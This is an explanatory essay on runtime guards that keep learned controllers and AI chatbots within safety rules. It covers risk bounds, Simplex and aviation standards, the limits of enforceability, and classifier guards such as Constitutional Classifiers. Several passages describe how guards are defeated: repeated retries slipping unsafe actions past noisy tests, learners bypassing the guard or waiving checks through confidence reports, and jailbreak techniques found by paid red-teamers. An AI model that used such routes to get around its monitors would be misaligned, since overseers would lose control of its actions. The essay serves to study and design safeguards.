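Because the formula leaves out the learner, each of its three numbers must hold for every learner, which is a demanding requirement. An engineer who measures sensor errors while a careful learner drives has found Γ for that learner. A more aggressive successor might corner harder and put the sensor in conditions where its errors are larger. Wan and colleagues point out that statistical ranges calibrated on one system's typical runs do not, by themselves, carry over to other systems. A hard physical limit on the sensor's error applies to every learner, because no choice of actions can change it.

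The same demand applies to η. To cover any learner, its value has to allow for one that calls on the fallback constantly. The Auto GCAS tests support a limit of one guard failure in every 560 emergencies. At that rate, a learner that needed ten rescues a day would meet a failure about every eight weeks.

The ε terms also add up quickly when a guard checks many times a second, so Wan and colleagues recommend removing them. If the guard works out its list by a fixed calculation, without random sampling, that is proven to include only actions safe throughout the range, every ε is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. All the statistical risk in running the guard then comes from estimating the state.

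That estimate must also be right about the whole state, because that is what Γ concerns. If a state has 13 variables, each with a 95 percent range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges are right at once is only 0.95¹³, or 51 percent. A guard that simply combined the separate ranges would therefore be wrong about half the time.

The designs in the previous section fit this scheme. In a Simplex guard with perfect measurements and a fixed switching rule, Γ and ε are zero, so only η is left. Barrier functions and shields also define the permitted actions before the learner's choice matters, as does AlphaZero's removal of illegal moves in chess.

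### How retries defeat a good test

Many guards estimate whether each proposal is safe as it arrives, instead of drawing up a list in advance. They might score the proposal with a second neural network or run a batch of random simulations. Engineers can measure how often such a test passes an unsafe proposal, but a measured rate of 5 percent does not guarantee that at most 5 percent of unsafe proposals will get through in use.

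Wan and colleagues show why this is wrong. In their example every available action is unsafe, and the guard tests each one against a different noisy measurement, with a 5 percent chance of a miss. The learner submits one candidate after another until the guard accepts one. The chance that the guard rejects all of k candidates is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance that an unsafe action gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ.

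This is 40 percent for ten tries and 92 percent for fifty. A learner can make repeated tries without any goal of beating the guard. Many planners routinely retry after a rejection, and developers often have a model generate several candidates so that the system can pick one.

The figures depend on how the errors are related.

| Unsafe candidates tried | All tests err together | Tests err independently | Worst case |
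|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

If every test depends only on the same faulty measurement, the candidates all pass or all fail, so retrying doesn't change the result. In the worst case, the errors never overlap, and each new candidate adds 5 percentage points to the total chance of an error until it reaches 100%.

A learner that also proposes safe actions will do better than this, but how much better depends on the learner. Suppose the guard passes 5 percent of unsafe proposals and 90 percent of safe ones, its errors are independent, and the learner keeps trying until something passes. If 10 percent of proposals are unsafe, the action that passes is unsafe about 0.6 percent of the time. With the same guard, if 99 percent of proposals are unsafe, that figure rises to about 85 percent. The designers therefore can't know how safe the system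 is without predicting how often the learner proposes unsafe actions, a prediction the guard was supposed to make unnecessary.

One remedy is to limit the number of tries and make each test stricter. With at most fifty tries and a miss rate of 0.1 percent per try, the chance of a miss in one decision cannot exceed 5 percent, however the errors are related. But a stricter test usually stops more harmless actions.

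Wan and colleagues' preferred remedy is to certify the whole list. A guard can still check proposals one at a time. The Simplex guard in the car does this, but it applies the same inequality to the same measured state every time, so the inequality already determines which actions would pass. If the measured state is accurate enough, retrying will not get an unsafe action through.

### Keeping the learner out of the check

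The proof also needs a no-bypass condition. The learner can control the motors, brakes and other machinery only through the guard, and it can influence which actions the guard approves only through information the guard has already recorded, such as the actions the machine has carried out.

If there is a chance p that the learner can bypass the guard and send a command straight to the machinery, the chance of an unsafe action is at least p multiplied by how often the learner would choose one. The theorem does not limit how often that is. Even a guard with a miss rate of zero cannot lower this minimum, because the command never passes through it.

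The second part rules out letting the guard skip its check whenever the learner reports high confidence, which a designer might do to save time. The confidence report is one of the learner's outputs, so the designers can predict it no better than they can predict the actions. The guard would never check a learner that always reported full confidence, so Wan and colleagues conclude that no bound below 100 percent holds if these checks are skipped.

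Even a network that isn't malicious can report high confidence on an unfamiliar input. A rule that waives the guard when confidence is high would then switch it off in one of the situations where it is most needed.

The guard can still use some information from the learner. If the learner submits a list of suggested actions, the guard can approve only those that are also on its own certified list. This can shorten the list of approved actions but never add an unsafe one. The guard can use information from the learner only if its certified level of risk holds even for the worst possible input.

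### What the engineers still have to provide

Wan and colleagues prove theorems and report no experiment on a machine. They also take as given a harm rule, a calculation of which actions are safe in each state and a design-time certificate for the fallback, all of which are hard to produce. The bound does not cover any kind of harm that the rule omits. Calculating the safe actions is the same problem that makes safe sets so hard to find for complicated machines, and the theorem does not make it easier. Engineers do not have to verify the fallback in advance, though, if a certified checker tests each rescue plan while the machine is running, as in the Black-Box Simplex design of Mehmood and colleagues.

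The theorem also covers only one guard on one route to the machinery. If a learner steers a vehicle through one guard and sends radio messages through another, what each guard needs to know may depend on what the other has allowed. Wan and colleagues say the risk would then have to be recalculated. They also prove that if the sensors cannot tell a safe situation from a dangerous one, no guard can be both reliable and permissive.

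The bound concerns only safety. A poor learner makes the machine less useful because the guard keeps rejecting its proposals, but in the theorem it does not make the machine less safe, provided η covers that many handovers.

The list condition is also strict, and a system can be safe without meeting it, because an action that lacks a certificate may be harmless. Wan and colleagues show that a sound list is necessary for any promise, valid for every learner, about how often uncertified actions get through. They do not claim that it is necessary for safety itself.

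### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation already has a standard for guards of this kind. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) sets out how an applicant could show an aviation authority that a guard keeps a drone's behaviour acceptably safe when the drone contains a "complex function". ASTM envisioned that applicants would use the standard as a means of compliance, a recognised way of showing that they meet the rules.

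The second edition of ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is no longer limited to unmanned aircraft. It presents the guard as an alternative to assurance at design time, and it covers functions, including ready-made commercial ones, that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The first edition was built around Simplex, and Hobbs and colleagues write that the second allows other kinds of filter.

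Engineers soon applied the standard to learning systems. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides from the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, treats a learned component as the "complex function". It makes the strong claim almost without qualification: the component "may still contain surprises", but the guard ensures that they don't affect the system's safety.

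The standard moves much of the burden of proof to the guard. ASTM requires the guard's components to meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment sets. That level determines how rigorously they must be developed and checked, and aviation demands more rigour where a failure would be worse. If only the guard can prevent a learner's mistake from causing a crash, its developers should expect a demanding level.

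F3269 also allows for several fallbacks, in which case the switch between them must also be verified. An aircraft might have one fallback for avoiding the ground, another for avoiding other aircraft and a third for staying out of forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that handles the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. An aircraft with this design could enter forbidden airspace while pulling up to avoid the ground. That would break the guarantee only if the harm rule treats the airspace limit as absolute.

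Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including co-authors from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, explain the reasoning behind the second edition. This shows official interest, but not approval of any particular aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes F3269 and its predecessor as the first certification recommendations for guards. It calls guards the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

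US military aircraft have separate airworthiness criteria, which the Department of Defense publishes in a handbook called MIL-HDBK-516C. A 2023 paper by Dunlap and others applies assurance arguments to these criteria for a neural network controller behind a barrier-style guard. Wan and colleagues cite this paper as a link between such guards and airworthiness certification. They also cite it for the practical motive that developers update learned components too often to recertify the full system each time.

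### Swapping in a retrained learner

According to Wan and colleagues, developers may retrain or replace the learner without a new safety argument, provided nobody modifies the three certified parts: state estimation, the calculation of the approved list and the fallback.

The condition can be hard to meet because in many machines the same neural network helps to choose actions and interprets the camera images. If the guard uses those interpretations to estimate the distance to a pedestrian, retraining the network changes the guard's estimate, and Γ needs a new justification. A guard with its own sensors and software avoids this problem. Developers also need to check updates for new ways the learner can act on the outside world, because control of another device may let it bypass the guard.

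In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) suggest more cautiously that engineers may not have to verify the complete system again after an update if they can show that the new component keeps the same contracts with its neighbours. A contract is a written statement of what is assumed about a component's inputs and guaranteed about its outputs. Engineers would still need evidence about the new component, but less than for a full recertification. Zheng and colleagues present these local checks as a goal for research, not as something certifiers already accept.

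Aviation standards bodies are also preparing rules for the learned component itself. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which will cover the component's design and validation, then its implementation and verification on the hardware that will run it. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year. *GURU* (2026) notes that this approach places learned components inside a development process with independent verification. The same paper reports that a US nuclear regulator, in an assessment, expects models based on physics, not learned ones, in roles that matter for safety.

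A developer who relied on the theorem alone could therefore replace the learner immediately and keep the same bound. An aviation authority would probably take longer to approve the change, since it may also want to know how the new learner was trained, how it performs and how often it will need the fallback.

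## Whether harm can be written as a rule a guard can check

The theorem of Wan and colleagues assumes that someone has already written a harm rule. The first premise of the argument for guards is that people can write such a rule and that the guard can tell from its observations whether an action would break it. This is easy to believe when the rule is that two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart, but much harder when the rule is that an assistant must not give bad advice.

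Computer scientists know quite precisely which rules a guard can enforce, but much less about whether an enforceable rule covers the harm people wanted to prevent.

### Violations that show themselves

A machine's behaviour can be treated as a run, a sequence of actions that may go on forever. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker) defines a *safety property* as a rule for which every violation occurs within a finite number of actions and cannot be undone by later ones. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) calls the beginning of a run that already breaks the rule a *bad prefix*. For example, if the rule is that two aircraft must always stay at least 30 metres apart and they come within 20 metres of each other, no later flying can undo the violation.

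A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, such as "every patient who calls for help eventually gets it." Any finite sequence of actions can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. A nine-hour wait doesn't prove that the hospital broke the rule, because a nurse may still come in the tenth hour. So a guard can never observe a violation of a liveness property, however long it watches.

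"Safety property" is a technical term that has little to do with danger. "The printer never uses blue ink" is a safety property, but "the ambulance eventually arrives" is not. Adding a deadline turns a rule like the second into a safety property. If the ambulance must arrive within ten minutes and doesn't, the rule is broken when the tenth minute ends, and nothing that happens later can change that.

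### What a guard can enforce by stopping a program

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a guard can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program step by step and halt it. Firewalls and most of the protection inside operating systems work this way.

The proof follows from what the guard can observe. It observes only the current run, so the rule must judge each run by itself. The guard cannot observe the future, so it must stop a run as soon as the run breaks the rule, even if a later step might have put things right, because the program might end before that step. The guard must also stop a bad run after a finite number of steps, because otherwise it never stops that run. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

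The condition about single runs excludes some important rules about secrets. Suppose an assistant has information about which of two employees will lose their job, and publishes a weekly report that must not depend on this. A guard that reads the report cannot check the rule, because it would have to compare the report with the one the assistant would have published if the other employee had been chosen. Guards against leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The guard for this rule has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and blocks messages in the second.

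Reading a file and sending a message are each harmless alone, so a guard that checked each action separately would miss the danger of doing one after the other. A guard that records whether the program has read a file can catch this, but it also stops a program that reads a weather forecast and then sends a birthday greeting. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest rule permits no actions.

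A guard that can only halt a program cannot enforce some safety properties. If no user may wait more than ten seconds, the guard can recognise a violation but cannot prevent it by stopping the program, because the user's wait continues. Such a guard also cannot force a seller to provide a service that a customer has paid for. In Schneider's example, the guard ensures that after taking the money, the seller's program does nothing except provide the service. A program that takes the money and stops obeys this rule. The guard cannot enforce the stronger rule that every customer who pays eventually gets the service, because that rule is not a safety property.

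Guards for cars and aircraft can meet some deadlines because they have a fallback that can act, but they don't try to enforce liveness properties, which require that a machine eventually reaches its goal. Abate and colleagues leave these out because enforcing them is essentially the same problem as designing a controller for the whole task. A guard that could do that would make the learner unnecessary.

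### What a guard can enforce by holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues study a more powerful guard, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require the guard's output to satisfy the rule, and they require the guard to leave unchanged any run that already satisfies it. A guard that can only halt the program meets both requirements for exactly those safety properties that allow the program to do nothing and that a computer can check on any finite run.

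An editing guard can do more because it can store the program's actions in memory before any are carried out. It reports to the program that each action has succeeded, and when the stored sequence satisfies the rule, it releases all of it.

Suppose the rule is that a program must eventually write an audit record if it does anything. The program transfers money, changes an address and then writes the record. The run does not satisfy the rule after the first two actions, but it does after the third, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting guard would have to stop the program at the transfer. An editing guard holds back the transfer and the address change until the program writes the record, then lets all three through. If the program never writes the record, neither action takes effect. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

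The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps returning to compliance. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property. A program could open a second file before it closes the first, a third before it closes the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close every file, but at least one file would always be open, so the guard would never release anything.

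Pretending also works only if nobody outside needs to see the action. Ligatti and colleagues note that a guard cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive a reply, and then decide that the email should not have gone out. Nor can it hold back an action that would have a different effect later. A car's guard, for example, can't delay a swerve for ten seconds while it checks whether the car should swerve. Editing therefore adds very little to a guard's power over a physical machine, though it adds a lot inside a computer.

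### No algorithm can judge every program

The guards above deal with actions as they arise. Some AI systems also write programs, and people would like a guard to judge, before a program runs, whether it will cause harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose one could. Then a programmer could write a contrary program that takes the code of any program and uses the algorithm to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. If the prediction is that it would stop, the contrary program loops forever, and if the prediction is that it would run forever, the contrary program stops. When the contrary program is given its own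 code, it does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, so the algorithm is wrong about at least one program.

Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that there is an algorithm Harm(R, D) that always correctly reports whether running program R on input D will harm humans. Someone who wants to know whether a program T stops on input I can write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
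2. Do something that harms humans.

The program reaches step 2 only if T stops on I, so it harms humans if T stops and harms nobody if T runs forever. Applying Harm to this program would therefore show whether T stops. This would work for every T and every I, but Turing proved that no single method can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, says that no such number exists. The program is safe if the conjecture is true, so a guard that certified it would have settled an open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps and saw nothing wrong, but the result would have been the same if the conjecture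 were false and the first exception came later.

The result also applies to more sophisticated checkers. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, consider a checker in which a learned model suggests attacks on a program and a second component tests whether each one works. A successful attack proves the program unsafe. But if the checker stops after a limited number of failed attacks and declares the program safe, it will be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the model's suggestions are. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) has a similar theorem for AI systems that judge whether programs enter harmful states. If such a system is accurate and trusted, it cannot have human-level reasoning.

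Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a complete method of containing a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds, because such an AI could run any program. They allow that approximate methods exist, but these would have an error rate above zero.

### Refusing whatever nobody can show to be safe

The theorem is about an algorithm that must give the right answer for every program. A guard's task is easier because it can reject any program it cannot show to be safe.

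*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the related point that engineers are interested in particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had thought such restrictions would make the AI useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER doubts that solving those problems requires running arbitrary programs, and the theorem does not show that it does. But CSER accepts that a complicated program can have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, even if they are predictable in principle.

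A guard can also watch a program instead of predicting it. In the two-step program above, the guard could let T run without a time limit and block step 2 if the program ever reached it. "Never carry out step 2" is a safety property, so Schneider's kind of guard can enforce it without knowing whether T stops. This works if the guard can recognise step 2 and if blocking it then is early enough. The car's guard has to act earlier, while the car still has room to stop before the wall. But it only has to predict the car's motion over the braking distance, which it can do without analysing the learner's program.

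So the undecidability theorem limits a guard that must approve code before it runs unsupervised, but not a guard like the one in the car.

Pérez-Acle shows that an n-bit list of rules that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program of about n bits. A longer list can approve more programs but never all the safe ones. If programs may only run for a limited time, an algorithm can give the right answer every time, but for some programs it will need about as long as the whole time limit. The guard can still work if some checkable set contains every program that it must allow and none that it must refuse. It may allow or refuse any other program. Someone therefore has to decide which harmless programs the guard must allow, as well as which harmful ones it must refuse.

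The practical effect depends on how often the hard cases come up. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the hard cases were adversarial rather than typical. This is encouraging, but a capable AI system does not write programs at random.

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 programs a day, ten of them harmful, and the guard can certify 900 of the harmless ones. It refuses the ten harmful programs along with the other 90 harmless ones. Either those 90 jobs stay undone, or people review the 100 refused programs every day to find the ten harmful ones, and safety depends on how carefully they do it. A company may accept undone jobs if they only cost money, but in a hospital refusing to act can be as harmful as acting.

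### Four harm rules, from easy to hard

**Keeping aircraft apart.** Hobbs and colleagues give a rule that a leader and a wingman flying in formation must keep 30 metres apart. A guard can detect a violation at any single instant using only the positions of the two aircraft, which instruments can measure. The aircraft cannot collide without first breaking the rule. The guard still has to step in before the distance falls to 30 metres, but the rule is about as good as a harm rule gets, though it covers only collisions between these two aircraft.

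**Limiting a drug dose.** Suppose a learner controls a pump that gives a patient a painkiller every hour, and that more than 10 mg in the body at once is dangerous. (These figures are invented.) A limit of 2 mg per dose looks sensible. But if the body clears half of the drug every six hours, about 89 percent of it is still there an hour later, and the amount just after the nth dose is

2 × (1 − 0.891ⁿ) / (1 − 0.891) mg.

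This comes to 9.2 mg after the sixth dose and 10.2 mg after the seventh, and approaches 18.3 mg if the doses continue. The guard checked every dose and found nothing wrong.

The guard can fix this by keeping a running calculation of how much drug is in the body and blocking any dose that would take it above 10 mg. This is a safety property that requires the guard to have a little memory, like the rule about files and messages. This kind of rule can handle harm that builds up slowly, as long as someone can say what is building up and how much is too much. Dependence on a painkiller also builds up, over weeks, but there is no agreed number of milligrams at which it begins.

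A pump that never gives any drug satisfies the upper limit, but it leaves the patient in pain, and if the drug were insulin, the patient could die. To rule out this harm, the designers also need a lower limit, and the guard must be able to give a dose itself, as the water tank's shield opens the valve when only one litre is left. If the pump is empty, the guard can detect the problem but can't prevent it.

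Harm by omission is much harder to check when the duty has no deadline and no definite beneficiary. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Pérez-Acle compares the inaction clause to a requirement that a program eventually answer every request, and proves that this is harder to check than a prohibition. If a program does something forbidden, anyone who watches it for long enough will see it. But no general procedure can confirm in every case that a program will always answer, or that it will leave some request unanswered. Asimov's law is also far wider than the pump's duty to one patient, because it covers everyone the robot might have helped.

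Blocking the delete command would not be enough to stop a learner that looks after a company's computers from destroying the customer records. The learner could overwrite the records one at a time, discard the key that decrypts them, or shorten the period for which another program keeps them. Schneider gives a similar warning about his rule against sending messages, which works only if engineers have found every way that a program can send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

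The loss can also come from steps that are each routine. A learner can safely delete an old backup to free space while the database works, or delete a damaged database to rebuild it while a backup exists, but if it does both, it loses the records for good. A guard can prevent this with the rule that nothing may delete a copy unless another tested copy exists elsewhere.

An editing guard can do better still by reporting that the deletion has succeeded, hiding the data for 30 days, and erasing it only if nobody complains. This works well when the deletion was a mistake, which is a good reason to prefer actions that people can reverse. But if a customer has asked the company to erase her data because a violent former partner is looking for her, keeping it for another 30 days could be harmful. The command is identical in both cases. Whether deleting or keeping the data does harm depends on who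 needs it and who might find it, and the computer may have no record of either.

**Giving bad advice.** The guard can observe little beyond the text of the advice. Whether "take two tablets" harms anyone depends on whether the dose is right, what other medicines the reader takes, and whether the reader follows the advice. Any harm happens hours later, when the guard can no longer block the advice. Nor can the guard hold the advice back to see what it would do, because, as with an email, the effects depend on someone receiving it.

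Designers can write narrow rules, such as never naming a dose above the limit on the packet. That rule would block a correct answer to a nurse whose dying patients need unusually high doses, and it would allow an answer that failed to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A guard that refused every answer nobody could prove harmless would refuse nearly all of them. Developers therefore replace the written rule with a trained classifier that judges the text, so the guard is also a learned component.

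### When protecting people endangers the machine

A guard often has to enforce several rules. Hobbs and colleagues list losses that a safety-critical system may have to avoid, including death, injury, property damage, pollution, damage to the machine itself and mission failure. The list doesn't rank these losses, and sometimes a machine cannot avoid all of them.

Suppose the leader in the formation has a pilot and the wingman does not. One rule keeps the two aircraft 30 metres apart, and another keeps the wingman at least 150 metres above the ground to prevent a crash. If the leader suddenly descends towards the wingman, the wingman may be able to keep its distance only by diving below 150 metres. In that case, a guard that enforces both rules has no action it can allow.

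This problem arises when one rule demands a movement that another forbids. It does not arise for guards that can only halt a program. Schneider shows that several such guards running side by side enforce all of their rules, because a stopped program breaks none of the prohibitions.

Designers usually resolve such a conflict by ranking the rules. Here protecting the pilot should come first, so the guard should send the wingman below 150 metres even though it may crash. For the second rule, the guard can then guarantee only that the wingman stays above 150 metres unless the leader forces it down. This conflict rarely arose with Auto GCAS, because a recovery that saves an F-16 normally saves its pilot too.

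A strict ranking can still give bad results. The 30-metre limit includes a margin, so the guard might wreck an expensive aircraft to avoid a gap of 29 metres that would have hurt nobody. The designers could use two limits, perhaps 30 metres in ordinary flight and 15 when the wingman is in danger. They would then have to decide how much risk to the pilot is acceptable to save a machine, and they cannot calculate that from facts about the aircraft. Asimov's laws are also ranked, with humans first and the robot's own survival last, and Pérez-Acle notes that the stories are about conflicts between the laws and cases that the laws did not settle.

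### When nobody broke the rule but somebody was hurt

The guarantee is about the harm rule, but the number that people care about is the chance of harm. The two are related by

chance of harm ≤ chance of breaking the rule + chance of harm while the rule holds.

The guard's guarantee limits only the first term on the right. In the drug pump example, the guard cannot measure how much drug is in the body, so its rule applies to the calculated amount. Suppose a patient with weak kidneys takes twelve hours, instead of six, to clear half of the drug. After the sixth dose the guard calculates 9.2 mg, which satisfies its rule, but the patient actually has 10.4 mg, which is dangerous.

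If one patient in 10,000 is harmed in this way, it makes almost no difference whether the guard breaks its rule once in a million treatments or once in a billion. The designers could instead write the rule about the true amount of the drug in the body. Harm to a patient who clears the drug slowly would then count as a violation, but the guarantee would rest on an assumption about clearance speed that is false for that patient. Kang and Kim similarly argue that in computer security, even a proof that a program is safe does not remove the risk completely but moves it to other places.

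Designers can look for these gaps before anyone gets hurt. Schneider recommends working out what a formal rule implies, trying it on particular scenarios, and building a prototype to see how it behaves. Running the pump's rule on records of past patients would probably reveal the ones with weak kidneys. Such checks find gaps that somebody thought to look for or that already appear in the records. Stricter rules also help. A limit of 5 mg would protect this patient, because clearing the drug half as fast can at most double the amount in the body. But other patients would get less pain relief than they could safely have.

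The second term also depends on the learner. One learner might give the painkiller only when the patient needs it, while another keeps every patient just below the limit all day. Both obey the rule, but the second will harm far more of the patients who clear the drug slowly. The theorem that holds for any learner puts no limit on this difference. To estimate it, the designers must predict how the learner will behave while obeying the rule, unless they can make the rule strict enough to permit nothing harmful.

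## When the guard is itself a learned model

People can often recognise bad advice without a written rule for it, and a neural network used as a guard can learn to do the same from enough examples. Chatbot developers train this kind of guard in much the same way as the model it monitors. The guard may be smaller and do only one task, but its designers still can't predict how it will classify an unusual request.

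Developers lose the proof when the guard is itself a learned model. The guard in the car keeps to its rule because an inequality that anyone can check separates safe states from unsafe ones. The theorem of Wan and colleagues requires every approved action to be safe, and nobody can certify this for all the texts that a network would let through. Developers instead measure an error rate by running the guard on a collection of requests and counting the misses and false alarms. This is the same kind of evidence that was too weak to show that the learner was safe, although it is easier to gather for a guard that only answers yes or no.

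Engineers also train guards for some machines whose harm rule is easy to write but whose safe set is too hard to calculate. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose state has 36 dimensions, far too many for a shield's table. Researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a safety filter, which kept the robot upright while people pulled hard on it.

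### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains guards to block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Training starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the guard should allow and what it should block. Under the chemistry list, for example, the guard should allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

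1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category on the list, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples, and a model generates attempts to get round the guard.
3. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text.
4. They train a language model to predict whether each example is harmful.

The result is two classifiers. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it, and after each word or part of a word it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the answer stops.

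*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a freely available guard whose developers paired each harmful category with harmless examples that fall just outside it. These examples teach the guard what not to block.

A classifier produces a score, so someone has to choose the *threshold* above which a score is too high. Lowering it reduces misses and increases false alarms. Sharma and colleagues limited false alarms first. On one public collection of long conversations, the guard could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the share of harmless requests refused, and on two other tests they set looser limits of 5 percent. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within these limits. The miss rate therefore depended on how much annoyance the developers thought users would accept. The designers of Auto GCAS made a similar choice when they ranked "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions".

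Anthropic put more weight on misses when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless, and calls these requests a safety margin. Blocked requests go to an older, less capable model. In the first days after the release, a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model.

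Retraining can make a guard intervene more or less often. After researchers reported one way past the cybersecurity guard, Anthropic trained a new version that it says stops that technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new version also interrupts more harmless programming work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules and retrained that guard, which cut switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Anthropic says the new guard still generally catches the harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

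### One hundred harmful requests in a million

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. Even if a guard has a low false-alarm rate, nearly everything it blocks can be harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
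| High | 80 | 20 | 500 | 14% |

At the middle threshold, the guard blocks 95 percent of harmful requests and only 0.5 percent of harmless ones. But there are 10,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. Lowering the threshold to prevent four more misses a day adds another 45,000 false alarms.

The number of misses also depends on how many harmful requests users send. If 10,000 arrive tomorrow instead of 100, the same guard at the middle threshold will miss 500 instead of five. The guard's error rate doesn't measure how many will arrive, so the developers have to predict how users will behave before they can estimate how much harm gets through.

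A cheap classifier can reduce the trade-off by sending suspicious requests to a better classifier instead of refusing them. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen their traffic, and the usual pattern is a cheap check on everything followed by a stronger check on whatever it flags. In Google DeepMind's version, the first check sends about 8 percent of traffic to the second. Together they perform better than the stronger model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run. A harmful request that the cheap check misses never reaches the stronger one, so the first check's threshold for flagging has to be low.

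### What Anthropic measured

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by paying people to defeat it. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, and none reported a technique that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary requests, which made it unusable as a product.

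The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. The guarded model refused over 95 percent of 5,681 attempts of kinds excluded from the training data, compared with 14 percent for the same model without the guard. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Refusals increased more noticeably for questions about chemistry. The guard also increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 percent.

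These are good results for a chatbot guard, but they are far from aviation standards, since close to 5 percent of the attempts may have succeeded. People hadn't spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so determined attackers could succeed more often.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its first check is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses calculations the chatbot has already done. It sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of trials on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of requests.

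| | Older design | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by paid testers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious failures found | 13 | 1 |
| Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Requests refused in live traffic | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost of the guard (older design = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

A serious failure here means a technique that got substantial answers to more than five of the test's eight questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a technique that worked on all eight against the successor.

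The successor uses much less computation. Its other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but when they measured the older design themselves, its rate was only 0.073 percent. The safety figure rests on a single failure in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's failure rate, testers would have found 3.7 failures on average, but they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The successor is probably safer, but this test can't show that it is four times safer.

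The figures also depend on who does the testing, because a test of this kind measures how hard a particular group of people found the guard to beat. For an intermediate version, the paid testers found no universal technique (one that worked on every question), but experts outside the programme did. Sharma and colleagues also reported no universal technique in 2025, but Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions one found in a bug bounty on the first system.

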